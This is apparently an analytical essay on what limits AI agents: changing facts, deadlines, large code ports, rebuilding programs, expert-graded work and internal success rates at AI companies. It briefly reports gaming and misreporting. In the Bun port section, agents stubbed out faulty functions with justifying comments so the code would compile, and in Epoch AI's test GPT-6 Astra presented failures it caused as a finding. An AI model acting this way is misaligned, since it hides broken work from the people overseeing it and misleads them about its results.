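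The agent has to reread the chat before it submits the form, then correct the rows that the new messages affect. This doesn't require quick reactions. Opus 4.7 kept the form in order but missed a late approval for a software purchase, and GPT-5.5 overwrote a row that it should have left unchanged. The problem is hidden state that goes out of date, much as in the experiment where agents trusted old notes about which files were unlocked.

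Stronger models may already be overcoming the difficulty of changing facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a partial score of 22% on the ten workflows with changing facts, against 42% overall. The corresponding scores were 45% and 49% for Opus 4.7, and 46% and 50% for GPT-5.5. If this pattern held on a larger sample, the gap in scores would be closing, and changing facts would be unlikely to be the feature that holds agents back longest. Ten workflows are too few to establish this, and companies have published only total scores for later models, without a breakdown by tag.

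### Thinking while the clock runs

In many tests, the environment doesn't change while the model thinks. *ARE* (2025), a paper from Meta, gives the example of Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending business and time advances only when it acts. In Meta's benchmark, Gaia2, time runs continuously. Its agents handle a simulated user's email, calendar, messages and shopping, and events occur whether or not the agent acts.

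*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), which uses Gaia2 to test its own system, describes two relevant groups of tasks. "Adaptability" tasks require the agent to change course when new information arrives, like the purchase orders. "Time" tasks require it to act within a set window or before a deadline, which includes knowing when to wait. According to *Gaia2* (2026), GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored highest overall of the models tested, at 42%, but failed on the time-sensitive tasks.

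Longer thinking usually improves an answer, but it can make the result worse when there is a deadline. Suppose an assistant has one minute to answer a message. A model that thinks for 20 seconds and is right 70% of the time succeeds on 70% of these tasks, while one that thinks for 90 seconds and is right 90% of the time succeeds on none, because every answer is late. A benchmark that pauses the task while the model thinks would score the second model higher.

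Long thinking also gives the facts more time to change. If they change at random, once every ten minutes on average, the chance that they change before the agent acts is 3% if it thinks for 20 seconds and 33% if it thinks for four minutes. An agent that thinks at every step takes this risk each time.

O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, cites November 2026 measurements in which Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest on a general capability index but took more than four minutes to begin its output and about 45 minutes per task. O'Shei concludes that it suits overnight analysis better than work that needs quick responses.

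Agents can finish a whole job faster than a person and still react more slowly. OpenAI estimated that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 workflow, compared with about 75 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The human median for the full benchmark is 1.6 hours. But if a 40-minute run took 100 steps, each step would average 24 seconds, while a person can close a pop-up in a second or two.

Generating the model's output faster would therefore solve only some timing problems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a mode that generates text up to 2.5 times faster. If a four-minute delay shrank by that factor, it would last 96 seconds, short enough to meet a two-minute deadline. Getting from 24 seconds per step to one second would take a 24-fold speedup. Part of the delay also comes from outside the model, since OSWorld 2.0's test setup pauses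 for three seconds after every action.

For a screen that never stops moving, an agent that watches continuously or writes a quick program in advance may be more practical than a faster version of the same loop. Speed would help even less with the purchase orders. A faster agent leaves less time for a rule to change between reading it and applying it, but if the rule does change and the agent never checks the chat again, it will still submit the wrong form.

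## Software engineering results

In May 2026, AI agents finished a software job thousands of times longer than a typical OSWorld 2.0 workflow. The job was to move Bun, a tool for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that made Bun crash. Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimated that porting its 535,496 lines would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. Agents running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 did it in 11 days, for about $165,000 at list prices. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.)

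Three engineers working for a year is roughly 6,000 hours. By METR's curve, an agent with a 16-hour horizon, the longest that METR's task set could measure reliably, would have a 0.6% chance of completing a job that long. The curve has no data anywhere near 6,000 hours, and one success can't prove the estimate wrong. But the port also had features that made its length much less of an obstacle.

### The old program as a specification

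Bun's old Zig code specified almost everything the new Rust code should do. Agents translated each of 1,448 Zig files into a matching Rust file with the same structure. Bun's tests were written in a third language, so they worked on the new version without changes. On Linux, there were about 60,000 tests containing 1.4 million checks. The Rust compiler provided feedback even earlier than the tests, listing about 16,000 errors that 64 agents divided among themselves.

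The port also split into parts, though not cleanly. The average file had 370 lines, and translating one is a short task. If the files had been independent, the port would have been a short task done 1,448 times. But they depended on one another, and none of the translated code worked at first. Agents had to rearrange it before it would compile, then repair it until the tests passed.

Suppose an agent translates each file correctly 97% of the time. It gets about 43 files wrong, and its chance of getting every file right is practically zero. If the compiler and tests expose 95% of the faulty files and the agent repairs those, about two remain, and these bugs can be fixed later without the port having failed. Checks therefore raise the success rate on each step and also stop errors from accumulating as the task gets longer.

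Bun's port from Zig to Rust introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Zig always ran a function call inside a check, while Rust dropped both the check and the call from the released version, which broke live reloading for some projects. In another, an agent left a placeholder number in the code that cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit the limit. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) argues more generally that agents miss an old program's hidden behaviour.

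GitHub ported the program that runs its Copilot coding agent more gradually. Toub (2026), the engineer who led the work, wrote in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. According to Engineer's Codex, the project produced over 800,000 lines of Rust in three and a half months, cost about $120,000 and took three weeks of Toub's time. Toub estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. The team replaced one component at a time and kept releasing new versions. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 separate changes, which the team checked with automated tests and human review.

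Speed also removes a common difficulty of rewrites, because the original has little time to change in 11 days. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years because other engineers keep adding features to the original.

### What people still did

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. Sumner then had agents translate three files as a trial before starting on the rest, and spent most of the 11 days watching for problems. When agents began undoing one another's work, Sumner banned the commands responsible. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced the faulty functions with empty ones and wrote long comments justifying the change. Sumner told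 the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

The empty functions show the limits of automatic feedback. The agents weren't making progress even though the number of compiler errors was falling, and it took a person to notice this. The test suite would presumably have exposed many of the empty functions later, though.

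Toub's colleagues at GitHub reviewed the changes and connected the new program to other software (Jovanović, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*). But nobody read all 800,000 lines, so confidence in the result rests largely on tests.

Bun's port to Rust also needed more work after it passed the tests. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, noted that the port still had no numbered release by 27 July, 74 days after Sumner merged it. Open changes proposed by Bun's automated account had nearly doubled in 18 days, to 2,475. Still, the port was already in use. Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun in a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

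Agents can also produce a large program without an old one to copy. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a product of about a million lines that agents wrote from scratch in five months, directed by three engineers. Each engineer averaged 3.5 accepted changes per day, so the project's roughly 1,500 changes imply about 430 engineer-days, or 2,300 lines per engineer-day. The Bun port added about 92,000 lines per day of Sumner's supervision, 40 times as many. Part of that difference must come from the models, since OpenAI's project began with GPT-5, and lines of code are a poor measure of work. But a gap this large is at least consistent with people having to make, one at a time, decisions that the agents working on Bun could take from the old program.

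### Rebuilding programs without their source code

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a task of the same name, which METR developed with Epoch AI. Without a human supervisor, the agent has to write a new program that behaves identically to an existing one. It can run the existing program but can't read its source code. It also gets the documentation, some example tests and a tool that scores its work on those tests. The 25 programs include data tools, compression software and interpreters for programming languages.

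A task counts as solved only if the new program's output matches the original's exactly on every test. About a third of the tests are hidden, so an agent can't succeed by storing the answers to the ones it has seen. The agent has no internet access, and Epoch AI scores its code on a separate system that doesn't contain the original program.

One of the programs is gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 did it in 14 hours for $251. Strictly speaking, gotree remains unsolved, because even the best rebuilt versions failed one of its 2,001 tests.

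Epoch AI's estimate of how long a person would take to rebuild gotree is 80 to 680 hours, at 40 hours a week. That is 7 to 57 times the 12-hour horizon of the previous model, Opus 4.6, on METR's main task set. This range includes Greenblatt's factor of 20 for software tasks that are easy to check, but it is based on one program, and nobody timed a person rebuilding that program.

Length still matters, however. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56%, but every model failed on the most complex programs. One would expect this if slips, drift or poor planning hold agents back even when the specification is exact. But the strict scoring may exaggerate the effect. If an agent's program has a 99.95% chance of passing each test independently, it passes a suite of 500 tests 78% of the time and a suite of 2,000 tests only 37% of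 the time.

MirrorCode also suggests that hidden state may be a much smaller obstacle when the agent can look up the missing facts quickly and reliably. The agent can't see the source code, and the documentation can't cover every case, so it starts without many of the facts it needs. But it can find out how the program handles any input by running it, as often as it likes. An agent filling in an expense claim has no such way to find out who was at dinner.

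METR credits precise specifications for agents' strong results on MirrorCode, but training may also help explain them. Developers may have trained models on similar tasks, and the models have probably seen the code of most of the original programs, which is open source. Epoch AI tested for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they seemed to have memorised. Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain most of the results, but Epoch AI couldn't rule out that it helped.

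### Small patches that pass tests and fail review

Agents have also failed on changes of a few lines. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, with tests to check each fix. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The original human fixes changed about 17 lines on average.

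The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing. When METR resubmitted human patches that the projects had accepted years before, the maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided the models' scores by 0.68. The adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the rate of passing the tests.

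METR's counts imply that the five models passed the tests on 56% of problems on average, so adjusted acceptance was about 32%. With METR's slope of 0.6, the difference between these rates equals 1.7 doublings of the horizon, or a delay of six months at the current pace, which is a noticeable but not huge gap in level.

There were three main kinds of fault. Some patches didn't fix the problem or had bugs that the tests missed. Others fixed it but broke something else. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Poor style alone can't explain the gap, because the gap was similar when METR counted every patch that maintainers judged at least 80% of the way to acceptable.

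Acceptance also rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but this is weak evidence for a growth gap. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at their release, and it reversed for one of the three projects. Acceptance would also be expected to rise more slowly in percentage points even if maintainers kept accepting the same share of passing patches. If they always accepted half, acceptance would rise half as fast as the test score.

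The types of fault varied by model. Claude Opus 4 produced fewer patches that failed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more whose only fault was poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5 (61 problems versus 63) but had substantially more quality faults. Code quality therefore seems to depend on how a developer trains its models as well as how capable they are.

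These are METR's newest figures of this kind, and Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old. The agents also had one attempt each and, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to the review. METR doesn't claim that the gap shows a fundamental limit, and thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. However, it told maintainers to ignore missing tests, which would normally be grounds for rejection. In METR's earlier study of 18 tasks, poor test coverage was a common fault. Those tasks required changes averaging over 500 lines, so quality problems occurred in both small and large changes.

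### Context that nobody wrote down

Maintainers look for some things that aren't in the problem description or the tests. They know which parts of the code other people rely on, which conventions matter and which solutions they have already tried and dropped. In the comparison on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers on the same problems, which gives some idea of how much this knowledge helps.

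If an agent knows no more about a project than a new contractor, a horizon of 40 hours in contractor time is only 2.2 to 8 hours in maintainer time. If both horizons grow at the same rate, agents would reach 40 hours in maintainer time 8 to 15 months after they reach it in contractor time. A maintainer's knowledge therefore makes a bigger difference than the gap between passing tests and passing review. But the comparison covered only a few problems from one organisation, and an agent can read a whole codebase far faster than a contractor can.

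METR's productivity trial tested whether AI helped experienced open-source developers work on code they knew well. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that in early 2025 these developers took about 20% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. This fits the view that AI helps less where people know the code well and judge work by unwritten standards. The evidence is indirect, because the trial didn't compare familiar code with unfamiliar code.

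METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that later models speed developers up. METR couldn't say by how much, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some left out the tasks they expected it to help with most. Unwritten context may still slow agents down, but by early 2026 it apparently no longer outweighed the benefits of using them.

### What a fair comparison would hold constant

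Agents completed a 6,000-hour port, while maintainers rejected half of their short patches that passed the tests. This seems to show that specification and checking matter more than length, but the results differ in many other ways:

| | Bun port | gotree | SWE-bench patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines | about 16,000 lines | about 17 lines |
| Model | pre-release Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | five models from 2024 and 2025 |
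| Human help | Sumner supervised throughout | none | none |
| Chances to correct errors | many rounds of tests and review | repeated scoring on visible tests | no response to reviewers |
| Standard | existing tests, then Sumner's judgement | exact output on every test | maintainers' review |

The difference in standards matters most. Sumner accepted Rust code that looked like translated Zig and planned to tidy it up later, but an outside reviewer might have rejected much of it. The SWE-bench patches would have scored far better if they had only needed to pass the tests. Successful ports are also more likely to become public than abandoned ones, so nobody can tell from the published cases how often agents fail at such jobs.

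People who carry out rewrites also attribute much of their success to the specification. sysdesign-wiki's *AI-assisted codebase rewrite* describes how one engineer and an agent rebuilt most of Next.js, a popular web framework, in about a week. The original account of that project lists four conditions for its success, starting with a well-specified target, and says the project would have gone much worse if any one had been missing. No one reports having tested this claim by removing a condition.

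MirrorCode would be a good starting point for such a test. One group of agents could have the original program and tests they can run. A second could have a complete written specification but no way to check their work. A third could have a short request from a client who answers questions but doesn't volunteer anything. All three would use the same model and budget and be graded on the same hidden tests, on programs that take people a day, a week and a month to write. If specification and checking matter most, the gaps between the groups on day-long programs should be larger than the first group's gap between day-long and month-long programs.

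That experiment still wouldn't show how much comes from training. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and is easiest to apply where a program can check the answers. Models have therefore practised most on tasks with good tests, so both explanations predict the results so far.

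Researchers could compare these two explanations by taking away the tests. If agents do well because they can check their work as they go, an agent that can't run any tests should do much worse, even on a familiar kind of program. If they do well because of practice, it should do only a little worse. Researchers could also give agents good tests for a kind of work that developers have rarely trained them on. In *From Translation to Superset*, Wang and Sengupta (2026) came close to this when they had a model translate a coding agent from Rust to Python and used the new agent's benchmark scores to guide each round of changes. But the model also had the original program to follow.

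Forecasts depend on whether agents are helped by checking their work during the task or by practice in training. If checking is what helps, a company could make its own work easier for today's agents by writing better tests, and work that nobody can test would stay difficult. If practice is what helps, progress on a kind of work depends on when developers find a way to grade it in training. The improvement in code quality between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 may be an early example of this, but confirming it would require Anthropic to say how it trained the two models.

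## Work graded by experts instead of automatic scores

Automatic tests can't measure whether a research question is worth a year's work or whether a chart is clear, so researchers have to ask experts to grade what agents produce on such tasks. METR and Epoch AI both published expert-graded results in November 2026, and agents did far worse than their success with large software ports would suggest. The usual explanation is that agents improve fastest on work that is easy to check.

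### Why hard-to-check work might lag

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever it did in its higher-scoring attempts at a task. If nothing checks an attempt, it gets no score and the model learns nothing from it.

Ways of checking work differ enormously in cost and speed. Scoring 100,000 attempts costs $100 if a test suite does it for a tenth of a cent each, but $10 million if an expert spends an hour on each attempt at $100 an hour. If the only real test of a research direction is whether it has produced results after six months, a developer gets two rounds of feedback a year.

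A vague check also makes each score less informative. Suppose graders mark each attempt as good or bad and are wrong with probability e. A good attempt then passes with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so the average difference between their scores shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2e. The number of attempts it takes to detect that difference grows by a factor of roughly

1 / (1 − 2e)²

Training needs about 2.8 times as many attempts when graders are wrong 20% of the time as when they are always right, and 25 times as many when they are wrong 40% of the time. Consistent bias is worse than random error because more attempts don't remove it. If graders favour long, confident reports, the model learns to write them.

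An agent also does worse during a task when it has no way to check its work, however its developer trained it. Suppose an agent produces a good result 30% of the time. If it can recognise a good result and has five tries, it succeeds 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% of the time. If it accepts 80% of its good results and 40% of its bad ones, only 46% of the results it hands in are good, even with unlimited tries. An agent that accepts every result stays at 30%.

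In most work that needs an expert grader, a model can't practice the task in training and an agent can't check its own answer. These two problems can also occur separately. A developer can train a model to forecast elections by using past elections, but an agent that forecasts next year's election can't check its answer. An agent writing in a company's private programming language can run its code and see what happens, although no developer has trained a model on that language.

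Some evidence suggests that training on similar work matters a good deal. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. Progress did not speed up in the same way on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems. These are also scored by a program, but models have to solve them without external tools, and developers haven't focused their recent training on that setup. If that explains the result, automatic scoring does little for progress until developers train on similar work. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the first reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in pace.

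Lower pay, rather than difficulty of grading, may explain why AI improves more slowly at some work. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho expected AI to improve more slowly at writing articles than at coding, partly because good writing is hard to measure and partly because it pays less. Ho put US software engineering jobs at about 1.7 million, with median pay of $133,000, and writing jobs at about 350,000, with median pay of around $70,000. That makes the total pay for software about nine times larger. Developers would have a reason to concentrate on code even if essays were just as easy to grade, and AI's writing could catch up quickly if their priorities changed.

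### METR's judgment tasks

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues concerns abilities that could speed up AI research. This research requires deciding which experiments are worth running and interpreting their results, as well as writing good code, so METR added open-ended tasks to its longer software tasks.

In one task, models had to design new tests of what AI systems can do, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

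Designing an evaluation is a good example of work with late and vague feedback. The designer may not discover a flaw until several models have attempted the test and someone has read the transcripts. The work also requires a new idea, because a useful evaluation has to measure something that existing tests miss. It has to be hard enough for next year's models, affordable to run and difficult to cheat on.

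A score of zero is stronger evidence the more designs METR graded. If it graded ten, a model that produced a useful design a quarter of the time would still have about a one in 20 chance of producing none. With 30 designs, a model that succeeded a tenth of the time would have about the same chance. A count of useful designs can also miss progress, because designs can go from hopeless to nearly usable without changing the count. The result is good evidence of a level gap, but it can't show whether there is a growth gap.

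The philosophy task tests whether a model can assess work rather than produce it. An agent that can't tell a strong argument from a weak one will have trouble improving its own arguments. But philosophical arguments have no answer key. If the reference scores come from people, human participants may do better than models partly because they share the graders' tastes.

Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has criticised claims about AI progress, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

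### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI gives models tasks that its own staff do regularly. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used a rubric for each task that listed what Epoch AI would expect from an employee. A model's score is the share of the listed items that its work satisfied, and 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

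The best models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision. They also warn that the models may have earned their points on the easier items. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

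In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs never produced an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, whereas a staff designer had made a simple one.

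Epoch AI published a further round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), on 17 November. It found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

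That preference could hold agents back in two ways. An agent that overrates its own draft has no reason to write a second one, which would explain why models kept their first attempts. And developers who can't afford expert graders may use a model to score another model's attempts. If the grading model has the same preference, training will reinforce faults that an expert would mark down.

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are 17 points apart here, even though they are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. On METR's slope, that difference equals about one and a half doublings of the horizon, or five months of progress. (As with OSWorld 2.0's partial scores, this treats an average share of items as if it were a probability.) Models with similar benchmark results can therefore be months apart on work that experts grade, which suggests that much of the weakness comes from how each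 company trains its models rather than from a fixed limit of language models.

An average of 82% may also be closer to full success than you would guess from a count of zero. Suppose a task has 20 rubric items and a model satisfies each one independently. It would satisfy all 20 items 2% of the time if its success rate per item were 82%, 36% of the time at 95%, and 82% of the time at 99%. Epoch AI could go from handing over almost none of its tasks to handing over most of them while the average rose by only 17 points. But if the remaining items are the hardest ones, as Hong and colleagues suspect, those points will take longer to gain than the earlier ones did.

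### Reasons to discount the low scores

Expert graders often disagree. Maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had once accepted. Suppose two graders agree on 75% of their pass-or-fail decisions, and each makes random errors at the same rate. Each is right about 85% of the time, since 0.85² + 0.15² is about 0.75, and would fail about 15% of perfect submissions. A rubric reduces this problem but can't remove it when graders must judge things like whether a chart is clear.

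The employee standard may also be stricter than it sounds, because Ho usually gets many comments from colleagues before finishing an article. If staff meet the standard only after revision, a model's first submission may fall short of it just as theirs would.

The samples are also small. A model that could fully complete 20% of the kind of work Epoch AI tests would still fail all 11 tasks in a round about one time in 12. Testing six models helps little, because they all attempt the same tasks. Larger samples are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Expert grading would add to that cost for each new model tested.

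Epoch AI's choice of tasks also affects the count. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI has partly automated that step. If evaluators drop each task once a model can do it, models will always fail the remaining tasks, so only a fixed set of tasks can show progress.

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes the Remote Labor Index as a set of 240 freelance projects, worth a combined $144,000, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent at first matched the professional on 2.5% of projects, and Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%.

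The rise took about eight months. On METR's slope, it equals 3.3 doublings of the time horizon, or one every two and a half months, compared with one every 3.6 months on METR's own tasks. The estimate is rough because agents started from so few successes, and some of the gain came from better software around the models. The result is still evidence against the idea that agents improve slowly wherever a person has to do the grading. Agents perform much worse on these projects, since the best one still failed more than four fifths of them, but these results don't show that they improve more slowly.

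There is hardly any gap between models and experts on GDPval, another benchmark with expert graders. It was made by OpenAI and covers tasks from a wide range of occupations. Professionals compare a model's work with that of an expert in the same field. Ho notes that GPT-5.2 reached parity with the experts soon after the benchmark came out. Ho doesn't think this means that AI can do their jobs, because benchmark tasks tend to be cleaner than real work, but this objection is about missing context rather than the difficulty of grading. If models can match experts on work that only experts can grade, the difficulty of grading can't by itself explain why they fail at Epoch AI's tasks.

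### Whether judgment is a task feature

If "judgment" means whatever agents still do badly, the common explanation that such failures come from a lack of judgment doesn't identify a task feature and only restates that the tasks are hard for agents.

The everyday meaning of "judgment" is a poor guide to which tasks AI agents will learn last. Players of the strategy game Slay the Spire have to weigh a small gain now against a stronger position later, which most people would call judgment. But Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. A program can check whether the player won, so developers could train models on the game.

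Many of the failures that experts find don't involve judgment. According to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' post, when the best agent completed 2.5% of projects on the Remote Labor Index, about 46% of failures were work below a professional standard. Another 36% were incomplete or malformed files, which a client with no expertise could have spotted. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article for Ho in February, Ho thought that data analysis, charts and not knowing Ho's preferences held it back more than the writing did. Those preferences were hidden from the model, and a good style guide might have supplied them.

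A testable definition should therefore exclude missing facts, obvious defects and pure taste. One way to do this is to compare experts with careful outsiders. Take pairs of finished results by different people who had the same task. Let A be how often two experts, who work separately, prefer the same result. Let R be how often an outsider, who has all the same files and a rubric that someone wrote in advance, prefers the one that an expert prefers. The amount of judgment the task requires is then

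J = A − R

Some invented figures show how this would work:

| Task | Experts agree (A) | Outsider matches expert (R) | Judgment (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in a tax return | 97% | 95% | 2 points |
| Choosing a research direction | 75% | 55% | 20 points |
| Choosing a colour for a book cover | 54% | 52% | 2 points |

Preparing a tax return takes little judgment because a rubric captures nearly everything experts look for. Designing a book cover also takes little, since experts barely agree on which covers are good and there is not much to get right. Choosing a research direction takes a good deal of judgment because experts can see differences in quality that nobody has managed to write down.

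Researchers can measure J before any agent attempts the task, so it counts as a task feature. They would have to fix the rubric and the time allowed for writing it, because a better rubric raises R and so lowers J. Some benchmark designers already do part of this work. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* describes APEX-Agents, for which bankers, consultants and lawyers write tasks with accompanying files and a grading rubric. To measure J, the designers would also need several human results per task and people to compare them.

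The definition can also cover work where nobody has specified a task. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing. In those cases, experts and outsiders could compare two proposals for what to do next instead of two finished results.

If judgment holds agents back, they should succeed less often on high-J tasks than on low-J tasks with similar length, hidden state and feedback. If judgment will also hold them back longest, their success should improve more slowly from year to year on high-J tasks. If neither happens, "judgment" is only a label for tasks that agents haven't yet solved.

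A further experiment could test whether an agent fails because it judges its own work poorly or because it lacks practice. The agent would write several drafts for a high-J task, and an expert would choose the best one without giving any advice. If the agent mainly fails because it can't recognise good work, the expert's choice should be much better than the draft it would have handed in. If it has had too little practice, all the drafts will be poor and the expert's choice will make little difference.

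Ho's test is the closest thing to this so far, and it suggests that better feedback isn't always enough. Ho gave Claude about forty comments on the article over two rounds. Claude added the missing charts and links but introduced new problems, and Ho concluded that rewriting the article from scratch would be easier.

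## Records of agents at work inside AI companies

Ho gave Claude one article to write, whereas researchers inside AI companies give agents work all day, and the companies keep records of how it goes. These jobs weren't designed as tests, so they include the missing context and changes of mind that tests usually leave out. But the records cover only the jobs that somebody chose to give to an agent.

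### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how coding agents affect the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
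| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Both the times and the outcomes are estimates. OpenAI described an earlier version of its method in a September post, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long a person would take. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 tasks in a hundred succeed, 30 fail and 30 are unclear, this method gives a success rate of 57%, while the true rate could be between 40% and 70%. Outcomes are probably unclear most often on tasks with vague feedback, so the figures are least informative for those tasks. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison, so the two posts' success rates may not match.

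Counting only unaided success is a strict standard. In the September post, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, agents completed more than 70% of such tasks when those with interventions are included. An intervention doesn't always mean the agent was failing, since the researcher may have changed their mind or lost patience. In METR's tests nobody steps in, so an agent has time to recover from a wrong turn.

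Researchers' habits affect the unaided rate too. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. Someone running four agents may look only at the finished results, instead of correcting the first odd step as they might when watching a single agent. Unaided success could therefore rise as people run more agents, even if the agents don't improve.

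The two October rates give a rough estimate of the time horizon. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the two bands are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, one doubling apart. The log-odds of success are −0.16 at the first and −0.62 at the second, so they fall by about 0.46 per doubling. Extending METR's logistic curve back to even odds gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. The 80% horizon is three doublings shorter, about 16 minutes.

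The 80% figure is very uncertain, because 16 minutes is far outside the two bands. The 80% horizon would be 34 minutes if the true success rates were 48% and 33%, but under four minutes if they were 44% and 37%.

### Monitoring and serving code

Success also varied by kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, OpenAI estimated agents' unaided success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for users. On METR's slope, the difference equals four doublings of the horizon, or more than 14 months of progress.

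Monitoring a training run shows that timing dependence doesn't always make work hard for agents, since the run changes while the agent watches it. But a run can last for weeks, and a delay of a few minutes seldom matters. Monitoring also provides steady measurements and rarely calls for a new idea. Model-serving code has to be fast and correct across many machines, and some faults appear only under heavy traffic, which an agent may be unable to reproduce. Hidden state and slow feedback could explain agents' low success rate on this code. But its speed is easy to measure, and agents usually do well when they can improve a measured score, so a measurable goal is apparently not enough for them to succeed.

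The difference could also have causes unrelated to these features. On the October slope, length alone would explain all of it if the serving tasks were about 40 times longer, say 13 hours against 20 minutes. The result also depends on how the classifier treats uneventful runs. If nothing goes wrong in three quarters of runs, an agent that always reports no problems would be right 75% of the time. Comparing tasks of equal length, and counting only runs in which something went wrong, would be much more informative.

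Agents seem to do well at one kind of work with a lot of hidden state. OpenAI staff say that agents excel at troubleshooting the company's internal research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one has stopped holding them. Posts in a main support channel fell too, and OpenAI doesn't think the questions moved to another channel run by people. A benchmark couldn't have shown this fall in requests for help. No public text describes these internal systems, but an agent can read the logs and run commands to find the fault, much as it can run the original program in MirrorCode.

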